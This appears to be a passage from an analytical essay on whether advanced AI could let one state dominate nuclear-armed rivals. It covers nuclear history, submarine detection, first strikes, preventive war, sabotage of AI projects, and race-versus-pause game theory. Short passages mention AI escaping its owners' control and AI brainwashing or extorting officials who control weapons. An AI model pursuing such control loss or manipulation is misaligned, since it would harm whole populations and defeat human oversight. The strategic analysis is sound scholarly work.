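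A shortage of nuclear weapons is enough to explain American restraint from 1945 to 1948, but unwillingness probably mattered more after that. By 1954 the United States had 1,703 nuclear weapons, ten times as many as in 1949, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could not easily deliver them to America. President Eisenhower's government still formally rejected preventive war at the end of that year, after discussing it. This is only partial evidence of unwillingness, because by then the Soviet Union could have destroyed cities in allied countries, and perhaps a few in America.

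### Do more nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Political scientists have looked for a general answer in the crises since 1945. They distinguish between deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, and compellence, which uses one to make someone act. A state that wanted to use an invention to dominate others would need compellence, which studies generally find harder than deterrence.

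Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states. He found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after accounting for conventional strength. He argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks. The side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher chance of one, so its opponent tends to give way first.

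In the same issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". In the data for their later book, ten of the 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded. They argue that a state making demands rarely has enough at stake to justify using nuclear weapons, could usually achieve its aims with conventional forces, and would face a fierce international reaction if it used the bomb.

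The two sides then argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann listed American threats that failed despite overwhelming nuclear superiority, including those against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990 and 2003, and Serbia in 1999. In each case the United States then attacked with conventional forces. These cases fit their explanation well, since no target had much reason to expect a nuclear strike, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when a state has no good alternative to its new weapon.

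The two sides disagree partly because Kroenig counts who wins a crisis, whether or not anyone made a threat, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count whether the target obeyed a demand. Kroenig's 52 pairs of states also exclude monopolies, because both states in each pair had nuclear weapons. A study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal includes monopolies among its 79 pairs of states in 36 crises. According to Downes and Glaser's summary of the study, a state was more likely to prevail when it alone had nuclear weapons, and this advantage shrank or vanished when its opponent had them too.

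That result seems to favour premise 5, but Downes and Glaser raise the serious objection that few of the cases in any of the three datasets contain a nuclear threat. By their count the share is 6% in Beardsley and Asal's data, 12% in Sechser and Fuhrmann's and 17% in Kroenig's. They searched for every occasion since 1945 on which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat, and found ten. Three had some success: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

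A success rate of three in ten is based on too few cases to mean much, but the dates of the threats are more informative. After Japan's surrender, the next threat on the list is a Soviet one in 1956. Downes and Glaser class the American moves over Berlin in 1948 as deterrence. On this account, the United States never told the Soviet Union during the monopoly to do something or face atomic attack. The record of those years therefore shows what the United States obtained without such an explicit threat, but leaves open what one would have achieved.

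Downes and Glaser also explain why the bomb could have mattered without appearing to. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons will avoid disputes in which it expects a nuclear threat, and enter only those in which it is determined or thinks the danger is low. Stalin knew about the bomb when he blockaded Berlin, so he had presumably judged that Truman would not use it over access to the city. A target surprised by a nuclear threat has not made this calculation, because it entered the conflict without knowing about the weapon. Japan in 1945 is their main example. If they are right, an unknown invention gives its owner the most leverage when it first appears, against an opponent who is already committed.

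Nuclear superiority may help a defender more than a challenger. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds that it gives a bargaining advantage to targets of coercion that have weak conventional forces. These targets tend to threaten escalation only as a last resort. The Western powers in Berlin fit this description. Their troops there were hopelessly outnumbered, but they had a nuclear monopoly, and they kept what they already held. A state with this kind of advantage could be very hard to coerce and still be unable to rule others.

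### If the monopoly had lasted longer

The stockpile passed the planners' figure of 400 in 1951, when it reached 438. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, a leak-proof Manhattan Project would have extended the monopoly to between August 1950 and August 1951. The United States would then have had about 300 to 440 bombs while the Soviet Union had none. Either better security or producing bombs two years faster would thus have brought the United States close to the force its planners wanted.

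This probably overstates what a longer monopoly would have brought. Truman approved a large expansion of production in October 1949 because of the Soviet test, and the Korean War led to further expansion. Without a rival, the government might have kept building slowly. The figure of 400 was also an estimate. The officers who studied the 70 cities two years later concluded that destruction on that scale would not be enough by itself.

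A ten-year monopoly would have given the United States a much larger advantage. By 1955 it had 2,422 weapons, and their combined yield was nearly 700 times that of the 1949 arsenal, largely because of the hydrogen bomb. An opponent with no nuclear weapons could hardly have survived an attack of that size as an organised state. Premise 5 fails for the bombs of 1949, but it might have held for later ones if the Soviet Union had still had no nuclear weapons. As with the R-7 missile, most of the power came with later models, and by then the rival had built its own.

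The shortage of atomic bombs largely explains why the United States waited so long to have enough for its target list, why officers doubted they could win, and why the Soviet army remained free to threaten western Europe. These limits need not apply to an invention that its owner can copy for free. A program that disabled an opponent's radar and communications could be ready for every target on the day it was finished, without a plutonium plant like Hanford or teams to assemble each weapon. Like the atomic bomb, it would still need an armed force able to exploit the opening.

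The political obstacles would remain no matter how many copies there were. Truman made no nuclear demand of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower rejected preventive war even though he had ten times as many bombs. Stalin responded to the monopoly by refusing concessions and devoting vast labour to his own programme. But Truman and Eisenhower made their own choices, and a leader with fewer scruples, or one convinced that a rival was about to catch up, might have chosen differently.

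## Whether an invention could defeat nuclear deterrence, and how rivals would react

The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons during the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but the United States and China, the main rivals in AI today, both can. Premise 5, that the invention is enough to dominate rivals, therefore now holds only if the invention removes a rival's ability to retaliate or makes that ability useless.

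A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this capability as central to explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Whichever attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in return. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

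### Why a poor country can deter a rich one

The political scientist James Fearon wrote a chapter on this question for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because a state can use them to attack an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's and 7% the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has far more warheads and other forces, but it has not been able to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

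Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A leader in AI could therefore have a far larger economy and much better drones than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to overthrow the rival's government.

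Nuclear deterrence has limits. A threat of nuclear war is believable only over something the threatening state cares about deeply, so a state with better conventional weapons might still take territory its rival cares little about. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons. An invention could therefore give its owner power over much of the world without giving it a decisive strategic advantage, which would require power over the nuclear states too.

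### Finding every submarine and launcher

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how an attacker might remove a rival's second-strike capability. The attacker could find and destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, stop the missiles in flight, or disable the networks the rival's leaders use to order a launch.

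Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers must rely mainly on sound, which the sea distorts, and modern submarines are designed to be very quiet. Winter-Levy says submarines have so much trouble detecting each other that they sometimes collide. AI could help searchers by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

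If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of tracking each, the chance of tracking all ten is about one in a thousand. At 90% per submarine it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Here again, steady progress could end in a sudden gain in power, because the chance of tracking the whole fleet stays close to zero for most of the improvement in tracking and then rises steeply. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A flaw common to all the submarines could expose the whole fleet, and one mistaken assumption by the attacker could save it.

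Mobile missile launchers on land look easier for AI to find. Armed forces already collect more satellite images than analysts can examine, and software that recognises launchers could greatly reduce the area to search. But even without AI as good as the attacker's, the defender can respond cheaply by building decoys, covering roads and moving the launchers more often.

### A century of sensing in ten years

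Submarines may become easier to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040, sensing would be as advanced as people had previously expected it to be in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles, each with a service life of about 42 years. Before the last one was deployed, sensing would already have reached the level planners had expected about fifty years after that submarine retired.

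The example is a warning about planning, not a forecast. Faster research might not make submarines easy to find, because some of the obstacles come from the physics of seawater. Even much better sensors would be useless for a disarming attack until a country had deployed enough of them. But submarines are unusually vulnerable to faster research, because a navy keeps a hull's basic design for decades while its opponents can keep improving their sensors.

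Equal progress by both sides might not preserve deterrence either. If a rival's sensors were as good as the leader's, each side could find the other's submarines and might fear that the other would strike first. But a rival doing similar research would know how good such sensors had become, and might redesign its forces in time.

### The case for an overwhelming advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes this view as a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, so a small lead grows quickly. The leader then develops new weapons with its better AI and makes them in huge numbers in automated factories. Aschenbrenner argues that the resulting advantage "would be decisive even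 against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of only months might be enough.

Missile defence shows why production matters to Aschenbrenner's argument. If each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of destroying a warhead, firing three at each of 300 warheads would take 900 interceptors and let two or three warheads through on average. If the rival added nine convincing decoys for every warhead, the same defence would take 9,000 interceptors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the economics favour the attacker, because decoys cost less than interceptors. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each missile, enough to overwhelm even a large number of decoys.

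Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a similar view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, nuclear retaliation, because the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities.

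Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a successful first strike might begin and end such a war within hours, leaving the victim unable to resist further demands. An attacker that could do this would not need to win the kind of long campaign that American officers expected in 1949.

Part of the argument that a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence rests on inventions nobody can describe yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we may imagine any ability physics allows, no policy could protect us, and the only rational course would be to destroy all such research immediately. He prefers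 to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a general's private coin toss without the necessary information.

Fearon is right that unlimited speculation is a poor guide to policy. But as Rendall and colleagues object, a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Physicists in 1935, for example, could not have described how to build an atomic bomb. The sceptics' detailed arguments mostly concern methods that people already understand, so they give better grounds for doubting a particular route to dominance than for ruling out every route.

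### Why sceptics expect deterrence to survive

A first strike has to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Fearon points out that it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and the people operating them. AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions that no real attack had tested. He doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

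Destroying most of a rival's arsenal would not be enough to defeat deterrence. An attack that destroyed 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that most leaders would accept such a risk. They imagine a president being told that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be sure enough to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons.

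An attack on computer networks might need fewer weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider it perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because bunkers can protect commanders but not every link between them and their forces. Yet such an attack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival restored its communications. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to allow retaliation after an attack destroyed its leadership.

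Rivals would also respond while the leader was still developing its invention. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon expects a much better shield to encourage more weapons of this kind. The leader would therefore have to defeat the forces its rivals have when the invention is ready, which may differ from those they had when work began.

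The time needed to produce a new weapon makes it harder to defeat deterrence. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a country must still build the drones, train people to use them, and make thousands of small decisions among people who disagree. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit of AI may go to whoever uses it to make their defence industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on government and society than on the AI itself. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might remove some of these delays, but someone must build them first, and a rival may see the construction.

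Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question in *Against racing to AGI* whether a small lead in AI would be enough to dominate a rival. They number successive levels of AI capability and suggest that level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. If so, gradual progress would give rivals time to stay close enough to avoid being dominated. The argument is persuasive for a broad military lead, but less so for a single invention that requires a threshold level of capability, because level 30 might be the first to reach it. Even then, a rival one level behind would get there soon afterwards.

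Military superiority also does not guarantee political control. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology and still lost. The United States held back much of its power in both wars, so they don't show what a more ruthless state could achieve. But they suggest that disarming a country and governing it are different tasks. A leading state that wanted only to stop its rivals from building dangerous AI might not need to govern them.

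Fearon makes one important exception, for AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders or the people who control its weapons. A nuclear arsenal would not protect the country if the people who would order its use were already working for the other side, and Fearon does not know what anyone could do about this. He finds near-universal mind control fanciful. But a milder version resembles Kokotajlo's suggestion that a company might take over a government from within.

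### Temporary windows of vulnerability

Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both treat second-strike capability as the main obstacle to domination and accept that AI could weaken it. Fearon calls it "certainly possible" that AI would reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation if the rival left its forces unchanged. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that a rival could be temporarily vulnerable if AI progresses faster than states adapt.

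The length of such a window depends on three delays. Suppose the leader needs *B* months to deploy its invention, the rival notices *N* months after deployment begins, and the rival then needs *A* months to restore its deterrent. The rival is vulnerable for

*N* + *A* − *B* months.

If the leader needs 18 months to finish, and the rival notices after six and takes 24 to respond, the window lasts a year. If simple measures such as decoys let the rival restore its deterrent in six months instead of 24, it finishes six months before the leader and there is no window. If the rival notices only when the leader finishes, and needs 24 months to respond, the window lasts two years.

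Secrecy is therefore especially dangerous here. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not see the United States adopting AI to process intelligence, because the change could happen in software using existing satellites. Such an invention would have a short *B* and a long *N*. A fleet of new interceptors would have a long *B* and a short *N*, because it takes years to build and everyone can see it.

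The sides disagree most about whether a leader would use the opportunity. Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be so large that an attack would carry little risk. Fearon thinks few leaders would see enough benefit in a first strike to justify the risks. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. The sceptics seem right that a cautious government would be unlikely to set out to conquer its rivals, but their argument is weaker if the leader is reckless or believes its rival will soon have the same invention.

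### How a mistaken belief could start a war

A rival may act long before a decisive invention exists. In another chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual pace of progress. A state that expected to lose its independence might attack while it still could.

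Suppose the weaker side rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of attacking first, which would prevent domination, at 30. It would then attack if it thought its rival had more than a 30% chance of achieving dominance. At 50%, for example, the expected harm of waiting is 50, so attacking looks better. Because this decision depends on the weaker side's estimate, it might attack even if the rival's real chance were zero.

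The example assumes that an attack would certainly work. If it had only an even chance of stopping the rival, attacking at a believed risk of 50% would bring an expected loss of 30 plus half of 50, or 55, compared with 50 for waiting. The believed risk would have to exceed 60% to justify an attack. Against a nuclear power, the loss from attacking might be 90 instead of 30, and then even an attack that was sure to work would make sense only if the believed risk was above 90%.

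The leader could try to reassure its rival by promising to treat it well. If the promise reduced the harm of losing from 100 to 40, a rival that saw a 50% risk of losing would expect to lose only 20 by waiting, and it would wait. But the rival may not believe the promise. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 argument about why rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. One reason is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. A leader that achieved dominance could break its promise, and nobody could punish it. To be credible, the reassurance would have to limit the leader before it became dominant, for instance through inspections or shared control.

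Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. An attack might fail to eliminate the other side's AI programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

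Even without a war, fear can make nuclear forces more dangerous. States that worry about losing their weapons in a first strike may prepare to launch them sooner, which leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. They may also build more weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about technological progress can change how much risk countries will take when they add AI to their nuclear forces. A mistaken belief that someone is close to a decisive invention could therefore do harm even if no such invention is possible.

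### Theft and sabotage

A rival that feels threatened can try to steal the leader's AI instead of waiting or starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while keeping out the most capable states requires level five. In the earlier example, a rival that saw a 50% risk of being dominated would attack. If it expected an 80% chance that stealing the leader's model would remove the danger, the risk would fall to 10%, and it would wait. Better security protects the leader's advantage, but it may also remove the rival's most peaceful way of catching up.

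Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose basing stability on the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one power tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, the others would disable its AI projects, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking its data centres. Because every power would know this, none would have much to gain by trying.

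*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because AI that improves gradually may never produce an event as clear as a nuclear test.

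Because of this uncertainty, the rival might attack a project that was far from a decisive invention, or wait until the leader already had one. The leader, unsure what its rival would tolerate, might hide its work or move faster to shorten the period of danger. Either response would give the rival more reason for suspicion.

### When states would agree to stop

Fear of the technology itself could instead lead states to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, so *W* is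 how much better it is to win than to lose. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, measured on the same scale.

A state will pause if its rival also pauses, provided that

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

*L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B*, which equals 0.15/*σ*, measures how much racing helps. A larger *σ* means the outcome depends less on who is ahead. If the states are equally capable, *L* is 0.5. If the winner also takes everything and *σ* is 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A mutual pause can therefore hold only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

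If the rival races, pausing is much less attractive because it cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. A second formula gives the point at which the state would pause anyway, here 8.9. For equally matched states, the two formulas give these results.

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is | Either a mutual race or a mutual pause can hold if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is |
|---|---|---|---|
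| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, *σ* = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Verification matters most in the middle range, where both states would rather pause together than race each other, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

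Now suppose that one side is clearly ahead and has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. If the winner takes everything, *σ* is 0.1 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause no matter what its rival does, while the rival prefers to race. The rival's chance of winning then rises from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion, and it is what opponents of a one-sided pause fear.

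In the model, the incentive to race also depends on what governments believe about premise 5. If they think the winner will dominate everyone, *W* is close to 1 and a pause is harder to sustain. If they accept Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons will still protect the loser, *W* is lower and they have less reason to race. Persuading officials that a decisive advantage is unlikely could therefore make an agreement easier, even if it did nothing to make AI safer.

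The numbers deserve little trust, because the 15% risk is an estimate based on surveys of researchers and nobody can measure *C*. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always wins. They also model only two players, who each choose once, and expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Much of their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes from polls, open letters and summits in 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of what governments would give up in 2026.

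### Whether the states are racing

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race would bring three dangers: a rival might win it, it might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. The last danger would make the usual comparison with an arms race misleading, because the winner's own invention could still ruin it. They also criticised Aschenbrenner's advice that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it to work on safety. His plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses.

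They doubt that the United States and China are in such a race yet. China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and the American government has allowed the sale of some advanced chips to China. They think American technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation, have promoted much of the talk of a race. But China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was.

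Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, since a state racing in secret would try to look as if it were not. Since October, American agencies have also treated some of AI's cryptographic discoveries as secrets, which is closer to the nuclear pattern than what Rendall and colleagues describe. Even so, their argument is a reason for a government to require better evidence than its own side's rhetoric before it concludes that a rival is racing, because acting on that belief could make it true.

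They recommend joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if governments cannot agree to limit AI. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. This would reduce the danger of an accident but not of deliberate domination. A leader that can reliably control its AI can also use it more confidently against others.

### A leader that slowed down

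On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), no safety incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and it moved more than 100 technical employees off capabilities work.

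*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead.

The worldwide effect was probably much smaller. In December the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that other companies kept working. If one of several close competitors waits, the others can reach the same capability almost as soon as they otherwise would have.

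Anthropic had earlier said that a lasting pause would require all the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down, and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The delay is some evidence against that view, since Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage without waiting for its competitors. But six weeks is short, and a company can delay one stage of its work while continuing the rest.

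The decision to give up six weeks also suggests that Anthropic probably did not expect a lead of a few weeks to give it a decisive advantage. The other possibility is that it feared its own model or thieves more than its competitors. Better security might even lengthen its useful lead, if it stopped a rival from copying the next model as soon as training ended. A leader can therefore slow down and still protect its position, so a voluntary delay is only weak reassurance to a rival that fears being dominated.
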